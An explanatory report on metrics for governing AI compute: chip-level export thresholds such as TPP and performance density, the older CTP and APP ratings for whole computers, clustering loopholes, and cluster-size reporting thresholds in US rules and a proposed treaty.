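# Cluster-level and system-level metrics for governing AI compute

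## What a chip threshold measures and what it leaves out

Export controls on AI hardware require companies to get a government licence before sending certain computer chips to certain countries or buyers. The current US controls on AI chips began in October 2022 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, gave China's military modernisation as the reason for the rule. BIS has revised the controls several times since, but the main test is still a number that describes a single chip.

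Developers train and run AI on thousands of chips joined together. A chip-level metric measures one chip's properties, such as its speed, and anyone can read it from the chip's data sheet. A system-level metric measures more than one chip, whether in a single installation or a whole country's stock. Governments rely mostly on chip-level metrics. It is unclear what system-level metrics could add, and whether anyone could observe enough to apply them.

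### Chips, clusters and three ways of counting

An AI chip is a processor that does many multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training or running a neural network. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia, whose H100 has become the usual standard for comparison. A server is a box that holds several such chips; Nvidia (2024) lists H100 servers with four or eight. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. Nvidia lists a speed of 900 gigabytes per second for the links between H100s within a server. Data travels between servers over a separate, slower network. A data centre is the building, with its power supply and cooling. It may hold one or more clusters, or many servers that belong to different customers and never exchange data.

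People often run together three quantities that need to stay apart. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of arithmetic operations that hardware can do in a second. FLOP is a total, the number of operations done over a whole job such as a training run. The installed base is a stock: all the AI chips in place and usable in a company or country at a given time. A simple product connects them:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running

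If 1,000 H100s, each with a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, run at 40% of that peak for 90 days, they do about 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Five hundred H100s do the same amount of work in 180 days at the same utilization. A limit on the speed of each chip therefore caps only one of four factors. A buyer can still raise the total by buying more chips, running them longer or writing software that uses more of their peak speed.

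### How BIS rates a chip

The American rating is total processing performance, or TPP. Its definition stands in entry 3A090 of the US control list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) printed in full:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

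MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. TPP is therefore the trillions of operations per second on the data sheet multiplied by the number of bits in each input. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both have a TPP of 4,800.

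If a chip handles several number formats (the number of bits used to store each number), the highest resulting TPP counts. The speed used must be the one for dense matrices. Many AI chips can run faster by skipping zeros in suitably arranged data, a technique known as sparsity, and manufacturers often advertise that faster speed.

The second rating is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

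A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, includes all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind used in advanced manufacturing processes.

A data-centre chip falls under the control if it meets any row of this table.

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| .a | 4,800 or more | any |
| .a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
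| .b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| .b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, are covered only if their TPP is 4,800 or more.

This two-paragraph scheme dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023); the 2022 version had also set a threshold for the speed of a chip's links to other chips. The numbers have not changed since. An April 2026 amendment, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), changed only dates in a note to the entry. The latest revision took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) groups its changes into four categories, none of which is a new TPP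 or density figure. The revision did change where the thresholds apply. It dropped a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had never enforced, restored the earlier requirement for three groups of countries (China is in all three), and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

The performance density thresholds apply to individual chips, but they address a concern about systems built from many chips. With a TPP threshold alone, a manufacturer could divide one large design into several small chips, each under the threshold, and the customer could wire them together again. A density threshold catches many of these chips, because a small chip made on an advanced process has high performance per square millimetre. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls outside all four rows only if its logic dies cover more than 500 square millimetres. At a TPP of 2,400, they must cover more than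 1,500. Small chips still fall outside the table if they are slow enough, and none of the thresholds depends on how many chips a customer buys.

For China and Macau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications using a second pair of thresholds, also based on the properties of a single chip. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, allows case-by-case review of exports from the United States of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse these applications. The exporter has to meet a list of conditions, and a US laboratory has to test samples of the chips. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip below both thresholds.

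### The H100 and the H20

Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100 in FP8, its 8-bit number format. That figure assumes sparsity, and the rate without it is half as high, according to a footnote to the specifications. So the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The 16-bit format gives the same result, since the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. At 64 bits, the H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 4,288. That would put it below the 4,800 threshold, which shows why the rule takes the highest value.

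These figures belong to the SXM version, the one for large servers. An H100 on a plug-in PCIe card comes to 12,104.

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the 2023 thresholds came in. It does about 296 trillion dense FP8 operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Its die is the same size as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.9. Both numbers are just below a threshold. With a die that size, a chip falls under paragraph .b at a TPP of 2,400, which is 32 points above the H20's.

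Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips counted together. It is 15.8 million for 1,000 H100s, and about 6,700 H20s reach the same total. Under the control list's thresholds, the H100s need a licence to go to China but the H20s do not, however many there are. The US government evidently saw this problem. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20 through a direct notice to Nvidia, but left the thresholds unchanged.

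An H100-equivalent expresses an amount of compute as the number of H100s that would supply it. Measured by TPP, one H20 is 0.15 of an H100-equivalent, so 10,000 H20s are about 1,500. Analysts use the unit to add up mixed fleets of chips, but the total depends on which property they use to compare each chip with the H100.

### What the sum ignores

The two fleets with equal aggregate TPP are far from being the same machine. The table below uses Nvidia's published specifications for each chip.

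| | 1,000 H100s | 6,686 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate TPP | 15.8 million | 15.8 million |
| Servers of eight chips | 125 | 836 |
| Memory on the chips | 80 terabytes | 642 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 terabytes per second | 26,744 terabytes per second |
| Maximum power of the chips | 0.7 megawatts | 2.7 megawatts |

Memory is the most striking difference. The H20 has 96 gigabytes against the H100's 80, and reads it at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. When a language model writes text, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory for each new word or part of a word, and this reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. A single H20 can therefore perform comparably to an H100 at this task, although its TPP is less than a sixth as high. Measured by memory bandwidth, the H20 fleet is equivalent to about 8,000 H100s rather than 1,000. Even chips with the same TPP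 can differ in memory speed. The H200 has the same rated computing speed as the H100 but moves data to and from memory over 40% faster.

Training a large model puts the H20 fleet at a disadvantage, because the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results and the H20 fleet has to do that across nearly seven times as many servers. Aggregate TPP does not account for the network. A thousand H100s in one well-built cluster have the same aggregate TPP as a thousand H100s in 125 servers that share a building but have no fast connection between them, yet only the first group could train a large model at anything near its rated speed.

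The sum also leaves out price, so it cannot show which of the two fleets gives its owner more performance per dollar, or how many chips a buyer with a fixed budget could afford. It leaves out software as well. TPP is based on a chip's theoretical peak speed, which no real training run reaches. An owner whose programs reach 40% of the peak gets twice the FLOP out of the same chips as one whose programs reach 20%, even though the chips' data sheets are identical. TPP can also vary with the choice of number format, since a chip's speed does not always double when the numbers are half as long.

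Aggregate TPP is still a fair first estimate of an installation's scale, and much better than a figure for one chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security has now put it into law for one purpose. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, created an end-use control, meaning a licence requirement triggered by what an item will be used for in addition to what the item is. The control applies when an exporter knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 758 H100s.

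The new licence requirement departs only partly from chip-level practice, because it covers only chips that already fall under 3A090 and products that contain them. By the list's numbers, a shipment of H20s to an overseas data centre would not trigger the requirement, even if the data centre held 6,700 H20s and no other chips.

System-level metrics come in five kinds, each suited to a different question.

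1. The size of a single cluster: how large a job could one set of connected chips finish in a given time?
2. The aggregate TPP of a data centre: how much rated performance is there at one site, or at several linked sites, whether or not the chips work together?
3. The total compute of a buyer or a country: how much has one company or state accumulated across all its sites and purchases?
4. The network between chips: how quickly can the chips exchange data, and so how far can they act as one machine?
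5. Performance per dollar: how much computing can a buyer get for a given sum of money?

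## Earlier export rules that rated whole computers

Governments restricted exports of whole computers decades before they restricted AI chips, and the ratings they used covered every processor in the machine. From August 1991 to April 2006, the American rating was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). US officials used it to decide which supercomputers a company could sell to countries such as Russia and China without a licence. Its designers had to decide how much each additional processor should add to a machine's rating, and the same problem arises in rating AI clusters.

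### How CTP rated a machine

The October 2001 edition of the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* gives the calculation in three steps. It starts with the "computing element", typically a single arithmetic unit. One chip may contain several. The element's raw rate, R, is one divided by the time it takes to perform an operation, in microseconds. For floating-point numbers, the kind used in scientific work, that operation is addition or multiplication, whichever is faster. For integers, the rate for addition is divided by three.

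The second step adjusts R for word length, the number of bits in each number:

theoretical performance (TP) = R × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

CTP's word-length factor is 1 at 64 bits, 2/3 at 32 bits and 5/12 at 8 bits. CTP therefore gave short numbers more weight than today's TPP, which counts an 8-bit operation as only an eighth of a 64-bit one. Suppose an arithmetic unit runs at 500 million cycles per second and can do either one 64-bit addition or two 32-bit additions per cycle. Its rating is 667 MTOPS, because the 32-bit figure (1,000 × 2/3) is higher than the 64-bit figure (500) and CTP uses the higher of the two.

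The third step adds the elements together, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The formula counts the first element in full and multiplies each of the others by a coefficient C. If the elements share memory, every coefficient is 0.75. If each has its own memory and they exchange data over channels, the coefficients get smaller as the machine gets larger.

| Position of the element | Coefficient |
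|---|---|
| 2nd to 32nd | 0.75 × k |
| 33rd to 64th | 0.60 × k |
| 65th to 256th | 0.45 × k |
| 257th and later | 0.30 × k |

Here k is the total data rate of the element's channels divided by 20 megabytes per second, capped at 1. The calculation omits k for the 2nd through 12th elements when they are rated above 50 MTOPS.

A small server with four elements that share memory, each rated at 2,000 MTOPS, has a CTP of 2,000 + 3 × 0.75 × 2,000, or 6,500. The 2001 list covered computers "exceeding" 6,500 MTOPS, so it would not have covered this server. A fifth element would raise the CTP to 8,000, which is above the threshold.

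The network matters more in a larger machine. The next table rates 64 elements of 1,000 MTOPS each, connected in four different ways.

| Connection between the 64 elements | CTP in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Shared memory | 48,250 |
| Separate memories, 20 megabytes per second or more per element | 43,450 |
| Separate memories, 10 megabytes per second per element | 26,350 |
| Separate computers on a local area network | 1,000 |

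The last figure follows from a note in the list. Exporters had to add up elements only where they shared memory or the maker had designed special hardware to join them. They were not to add up elements connected by local or wide area networks, or by any link that depends on software. So the same processors could lose 98% of their rating if the owner connected them with ordinary office equipment.

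Unlike aggregate TPP, CTP included a measure of the network, but it was crude. The factor k stayed at 1 above 20 megabytes per second, so a channel a hundred times faster did not raise the rating further.

Two neighbouring entries covered parts that could be used to build a bigger computer. One covered electronic assemblies designed to be combined, if the combination could exceed the CTP limit. The other covered equipment specially designed to connect computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, so network thresholds also predate the AI controls. That entry excluded the wiring inside a computer, passive equipment and the controllers that attach a computer to a network.

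### Limits that kept rising

From January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in Tier 1, needed no licences. Tier 4 countries, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially nothing. The debate was mostly about Tier 3, which had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the highest CTP that a civilian buyer in Tier 3 could get without an individual licence.

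| Date | Tier 3 limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| By December 2003 | 190,000 |

The rules behind these figures include *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) and *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), both from the Bureau of Export Administration, which was later renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The last figure comes from BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The limit rose 27-fold in under eight years. Military buyers in Tier 3 had a separate limit of 2,000 MTOPS in 1996, which the government abolished in August 2000.

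Officials set the limits largely by predicting which computers would soon be on general sale. In 1999 the administration promised to review the limits every six months, and *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (Federal Register, 2000) repeated the commitment. For the August 2000 increase, computer makers told the government to expect eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS on general sale by early 2001, and the government set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS. Such forecasts could be wrong. The government justified a later increase by saying it expected 32-processor servers to arrive, but auditors found only one company in ten with such a system, IT World Canada reported.

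An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which did not represent the main panel's views, had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and proposed tying them to an index. Any fixed limit on absolute performance, whether for a chip or a whole computer, becomes outdated as hardware improves.

### Notices and inspections from 1998

The relaxed rules of 1996 cut the number of individual supercomputer licences by almost 90%. Congress then learned that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American machines, according to the opening statement in *Senate Hearing 105-871*. Congress responded by adding two duties unrelated to the formula in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country, and if the Department of Defense,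 Energy or State objected within ten days, the export needed a licence. Commerce also had to check on the machines after delivery. The Bureau of Export Administration (1998) set up a special team to handle the volume.

The General Accounting Office (GAO) found in *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* that exporters gave notice of 938 proposed sales, most of which went ahead without a licence. GAO, now called the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. Companies shipped 390 machines in fiscal year 1998, and Commerce completed checks on 104 of them, or 27%. Commerce called all 104 checks favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing at odds with the licence or exemption.

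That result is weaker than it sounds, because the unchecked machines were concentrated in China. Almost two-thirds of the 286 had gone there, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). *HR 1962 IH*, a U.S. House bill from the same year, put the number there at 190 and cited the Secretary of Commerce as reporting that China had not allowed the checks. Nearly half of all the machines exported that year were therefore in China and uninspected. Another check, still unfinished when Commerce reported its 104 successes, found the possible diversion of two computers to a military user.

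Commerce increased its visits to over 240 the following year, while exports to Tier 3 rose to nearly 700 machines, 473 of them to China, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Increase in Computer Exports and Verifications* (1999). Even if every visit concerned one of that year's machines, about two-thirds went unvisited. An inspector can also confirm where a computer is much more reliably than what its owner runs on it.

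Later figures for all kinds of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) look no better. Commerce completed 428 checks on exports to countries of concern over fiscal years 2000 to 2002, about 6% of the shipments. FreightWaves, citing a GAO study, reported that only 325 had favourable results. According to the Arms Control Association, inspectors often did not know which conditions the buyer was supposed to follow.

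### Buyers who built their own

In late 2000, exporters had to give notice for computers starting at 12,500 MTOPS, which was below the licence limit. But notices, inspections and licences all applied to single machines, so a buyer could order many smaller computers that fell under none of these rules and connect them after delivery. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the control system ineffective for this reason. People had built clusters from ordinary parts with ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Commerce's technical advisory committee had reported the figure in May 1999, and Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed it in February 2000. The administration's reports to Congress on the new limits discussed clustering but did not mention that clusters had already exceeded those limits.

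The 70,000 figure needs some care because, as GAO itself warned, multiplying one machine's rating by the number of processors overlooks the time a cluster spends handing out tasks and exchanging results. Livermore estimated that clusters of ordinary parts performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, but clustering added only 10 to 30% to the price of the computers.

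*Building on the Basics* (1995), a study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart for the Defense and Commerce departments, concluded that advances in clustering would make high-performance computing harder to control worldwide. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the researchers tried to find the performance level below which controls stop working, and decided that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too costly and increasingly ineffective. The study supplied much of the basis for the 1995 policy, which Tier 3's civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS reflected, so that limit was in part an estimate of what governments could still control.

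GAO collected twelve ideas for improving the controls but did not test whether they were feasible, and most would not have addressed clusters. Counting processors would have been simpler than calculating MTOPS, but the industry could not agree on what a processor was. Rating a computer by its empty slots as well as its installed chips would have accounted for later upgrades but not for clusters. Controlling network equipment would have addressed clusters directly, but officials and companies told GAO that the equipment was relatively cheap and made all over the world. The Commerce and Defense departments generally accepted GAO's findings about clusters and MTOPS. They rejected its call for an expert panel, saying they were already studying the matter, but supplied no evidence of a systematic review when GAO asked for it.

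Defenders of the old system made some good points. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) maintained that CTP had worked effectively for more than a decade across many kinds of computer. It also stated that an export rating has to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number for each machine. Those requirements rule out many measures that are more accurate, including benchmarks, whose results change with the operating system.

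Clusters also had practical limits. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Livermore thought this would be less of a problem for India and China, which had plenty of skilled, inexpensive labour. More important, some problems cannot be split into pieces for separate computers to work on at once. For those a buyer still needed a traditional supercomputer, and industry experts put the whole market for such machines at around 300 a year, few enough for a licensing office to track.

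The administration's claim that most countries had too little experience to use such machines for military purposes was much weaker. It relied on *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, who had asked the US government which countries could use these computers for which purposes and had received few answers. The study listed 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO found 22 such applications in the President's August 2000 report.

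### Adjusted Peak Performance

By 2006 the US government had decided to focus on the few machines it could still control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The United States and Japan had proposed the new formula to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (40 at the time) that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods to control. All members accepted it in December 2005.

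APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is a processor's peak rate of additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Under the rule, a vector processor has built-in instructions that work on long rows of numbers at once and at least eight registers that each hold 64 or more numbers. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the 2006 limit for computers was 0.75 WT.

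BIS gave two main reasons for the change. CTP counted operations on short numbers, which cheap desktop processors could by then do quickly for video and sound, and this could double the rating of machines that were no better at scientific work. It also undervalued vector supercomputers, which came closer to their peak speed on real programs. The 0.9 reflects the share of the peak that vector machines reached on the applications officials cared about, and BIS called the 0.3 a rough approximation. BIS also considered formulas that included memory or network speed, but these were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

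APP dropped CTP's sliding discounts, so a processor counted either at its full weight or not at all. BIS's guide explains that exporters did not add together the performance of computers joined by standard networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, so a cluster of that kind had the APP of its fastest single server. If the network was a manufacturer's own high-performance design, every processor counted.

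| System | Processors | APP in WT |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cluster of four-processor Opteron servers | any number | 0.00624 |
| Cray XT3, with Opteron processors | 1,024 | 1.60 |
| Cray XT3, with Opteron processors | 4,096 | 6.39 |
| Cray X1E, with vector processors | 1,024 | 16.6 |

The cluster and the Cray XT3 use processors of the same speed. With 1,024 processors, the Cray is rated at more than twice the limit, while 256 Ethernet servers with the same total are rated at less than a hundredth of it. BIS knew about this gap and set the limit at 0.75 WT partly because Chinese clusters built from commodity parts were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The record-keeping and inspection duties from the 1998 act stayed in force.

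Export rules still use APP. In February 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the licence exemption named after it to implement decisions that the Wassenaar members had made in December 2021. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025), which puts the Wassenaar controls into EU law, still has a category for computers. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list, which uses the same numbering and was amended in 2025, controls software specially designed for developing or producing computers above 24 WT, 600 times the 2006 Wassenaar level for computer software of 0.04 WT. Some countries still require CTP ratings, and Intel has continued to publish them for customers there. One of its Itanium processors is rated at 160,930 MTOPS, not far below the 2003 limit for an entire supercomputer.

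APP is a poor measure of AI performance because it counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about 3% of its 8-bit speed. Even so, the chip's APP is about 20 WT at the non-vector weight, or 27 times the 2006 limit for a whole computer. But a chip with no 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however quickly it trains a neural network. BIS removed operations on shorter numbers from the formula in 2006 because it considered them a distortion, but AI developers now use those operations most. For the AI controls of October 2022, the agency wrote new chip thresholds that count them, along with a separate definition of a supercomputer.

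## Thresholds on the size of a single cluster

A government that wants to regulate clusters has to define them. A definition needs a measure of capacity, a test for whether two machines belong to the same cluster (usually a minimum network speed), and a physical boundary, such as a building. Four definitions published between 2022 and 2025 differ widely on these points. The strictest covers 17 H100s in one room, while the loosest excludes a cluster of 50,000 H100s and possibly one of 100,000.

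### The supercomputer definition of 2022

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its first AI chip thresholds and defined a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet or less. One petaflop is 1,000 trillion floating-point operations per second.

These number formats suit the machines BIS was concerned about. In its rule, BIS cited Chinese work on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and scientific programs for such work rely heavily on 64-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so 1,493 of them reach the threshold. The definition works less well for chips built purely for AI, because a chip that handles only 8-bit and 16-bit numbers adds nothing to the total. Adjusted Peak Performance has the same gap.

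The Bureau of Industry and Security's glossary explains how the volume limit was derived. A rack four feet wide, four feet deep and 6.5 feet tall takes up 104 cubic feet, so the limit corresponds to 400 such racks on 6,400 square feet of floor. The volume may include empty space between racks and may extend over adjacent floors of a building.

The volume limit works as a density test for whole machines, much like performance density for chips. A system qualifies if it averages 250 trillion 64-bit operations per second per rack over the full 400 racks, and four H100s per rack are enough to reach that. The 1,493 H100s fit into 187 eight-chip servers, which would fill fewer than half of the racks even at one server per rack. The limit therefore excludes few clusters of modern AI chips, and mostly excludes slower equipment spread through a large building.

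The definition sets no minimum network speed. It relies on the word "system", which the regulations define as any combination of items that "operate together to perform a function". A note adds that a supercomputer typically has thousands of closely coupled cores. This wording is clear enough for a machine that runs one simulation at a time, but much less clear for a data centre that rents 1,500 H100s to 200 customers, because the chips could operate together but on most days do not.

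### Licences for parts of a supercomputer

An end-use control in the same 2022 rule gives the definition practical force. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that certain chips, computers or components will help to develop, build, run, install or repair a supercomputer in China. By February 2025, the requirement also covered Macau and every country under a US arms embargo, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* from that month.

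The control also covers chips that fall below the chip thresholds. Its list of items includes entry 3A991, where BIS put high-performance chips rated too low for 3A090. A company can normally sell such chips to a Chinese civilian buyer without a licence, but it needs one if it knows that they will go into a supercomputer. Adding a system-level metric to a chip-level one can therefore let regulators treat the same chip differently depending on the machine it will join.

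No licence exception applies, so a spare part that could ordinarily go to China under the exception for replacements needs a licence if it is for a supercomputer. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications. The main group it treats differently is users with headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries. Under the 2025 text, BIS presumes approval for them unless they are majority-owned from Macau or an embargoed country.

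However, this part of the control applies only to machines located in one of the listed countries, so it does not cover a supercomputer that a Chinese company builds elsewhere. A neighbouring paragraph does apply to companies headquartered in China when they operate abroad, but it covers only specified advanced chips, which are again rated individually.

A more basic difficulty is that the exporter has to know about the customer's other hardware and plans. A seller can calculate TPP from a data sheet, but the data sheet cannot show that the customer already owns 1,200 chips from another supplier and plans to connect the new ones to them. When asked whether it would publish a list of known Chinese supercomputer users, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that it expected firms to check for themselves whether customers exceeded the thresholds.

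BIS had already named some of the best-known supercomputer owners. The 2022 rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements, and seven of the 28 are national supercomputing centres. A seller dealing with one of these organisations doesn't need to count petaflops. The definition matters for customers that BIS has not listed, which are usually the ones the seller knows least about.

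BIS expected the new section of the regulations, which also restricted supplies to advanced chip factories, to produce five additional licence applications a year. It expected 1,600 from the new entries for chips and the computers containing them. With so few applications under the new section, BIS would learn little about clusters from the licensing process. The low number does not prove that the supercomputer control was weak, because a seller who turns down a suspicious order never files an application.

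### Executive Order 14110 and the meaning of 10²⁰

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a cluster threshold to gather information inside the United States. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would have to report its existence, location and total computing power, but the order did not prohibit anyone from building one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the order's thresholds as 10²⁰ operations per second and networking of 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). The order covered a cluster only if it met both thresholds and its machines were in a single data centre. Spreading work over several sites weakens any threshold applied to one site at a time.

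The order did not specify a number format for the 10²⁰ operations, and the number of chips needed to reach that threshold depends heavily on the format. The next table shows how many H100s are needed under four readings, calculated by dividing 10²⁰ by the chip's speed.

| Reading | Trillion operations per second per H100 | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers, with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 |
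| 8-bit numbers, without sparsity | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| 16-bit numbers, without sparsity | 989 | 101,000 |
| 64-bit numbers | 67 | 1.49 million |

The 8-bit and 16-bit readings in the two middle rows are both reasonable, while the 64-bit reading is not plausible for AI training. The order referred to a theoretical maximum, which favours the fastest format the chip supports. It also referred to training AI, and developers have trained models in both 8-bit and 16-bit formats. A company with 70,000 H100s in one well-connected building would have to report on the 8-bit reading but not on the 16-bit one. A chip that runs twice as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers would widen the range by another factor of two.

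TPP largely avoids the problem, since an H100 has practically the same rating at 8 bits as at 16. The order's threshold is 800 million aggregate TPP if it refers to 8-bit operations and 1.6 billion if it refers to 16-bit operations, so the government would have had to choose between them to state the threshold in TPP.

Despite the ambiguity, a threshold of roughly 10²⁰ operations per second made sense for the order's purpose. The order also required reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster with a peak of exactly 10²⁰ operations per second, running at half that rate, performs 10²⁶ operations in 23 days. The threshold therefore covered owners who could train a reportable model in under a month, but missed owners of smaller clusters who were willing to wait longer. A cluster a tenth of the size would need about eight months.

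### The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024

In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule setting out how the reports would work (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the 10²⁰ figure. Owners would count operations without sparsity, which removes the first row of the table, and would count each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, as TPP does. BIS still did not specify a number format.

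The proposal also raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) pointed out. This narrowed the rule, since a cluster with 200 Gbit/s networking would meet the order's condition but not the proposal's. A speed of 300 Gbit/s is 37.5 gigabytes per second, about 4% of the speed Nvidia lists for the links between H100s inside a server.

The machines had to be "transitively connected" at that speed. If server A has a fast enough link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the cluster even though A and C have no direct link. This suits real data centres, where servers connect through switches. But the proposal did not specify whether the 300 Gbit/s applied to each cable, chip or server. A server with four 100 Gbit/s connections has 400 Gbit/s in total, so it would meet the threshold if the figure applied per server but not if it applied per cable.

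The proposal no longer included the phrase about a single data centre. It referred only to "data center networking", which could cover two buildings joined by a fast enough link.

The duty would apply to US citizens, permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. They would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October if they had a qualifying cluster or training run, or planned one within six months. BIS would then send questions, and they would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one. An owner with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

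The draft's questions covered four topics: training activities and their security, ownership and protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), results of safety testing, and other information bearing on safety or national security. None of these topics covers a cluster's location or computing power, although the order had called for both. BIS could have added questions about them, because the list was a minimum. Still, the cluster threshold seems to have served mainly to identify companies that might be training large models.

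BIS invited public comment until October 11, 2024 on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store the sensitive data. It estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours, or about eight weeks of one employee's time. That is a small burden for a company with 50,000 H100s.

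President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, including the instruction that BIS had been carrying out. BIS's other authority did not depend on the order. It was the Defense Production Act, which lets the President collect information from industry for national defence.

Ansari argues that the order showed compute reporting to be administratively workable, but that nobody had tested whether companies with a reason to mislead would report accurately. For clusters, even the claim that reporting is workable is overstated. BIS had run one mandatory survey, in January 2024, and had sent it to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. The survey showed that known companies will answer a questionnaire, but it provided little evidence of whether an agency could find the owner of a cluster it had not heard of.

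### A treaty threshold of 16 H100s

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a far lower threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects AI much smarter than people to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would require governments to register and monitor every "covered chip cluster" above 16 H100-equivalents. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

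The treaty defines an H100-equivalent as a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is an aggregate TPP of 253,184 regardless of number format. Chips count together if they meet any one of three conditions: they are in the same place, the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or someone has networked them to work on a job together. An owner has to fail all three conditions to avoid the treaty's threshold, whereas failing one was enough to avoid reporting under the US order. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are a covered cluster even if they aren't connected, and so is a single GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's 72-chip rack.

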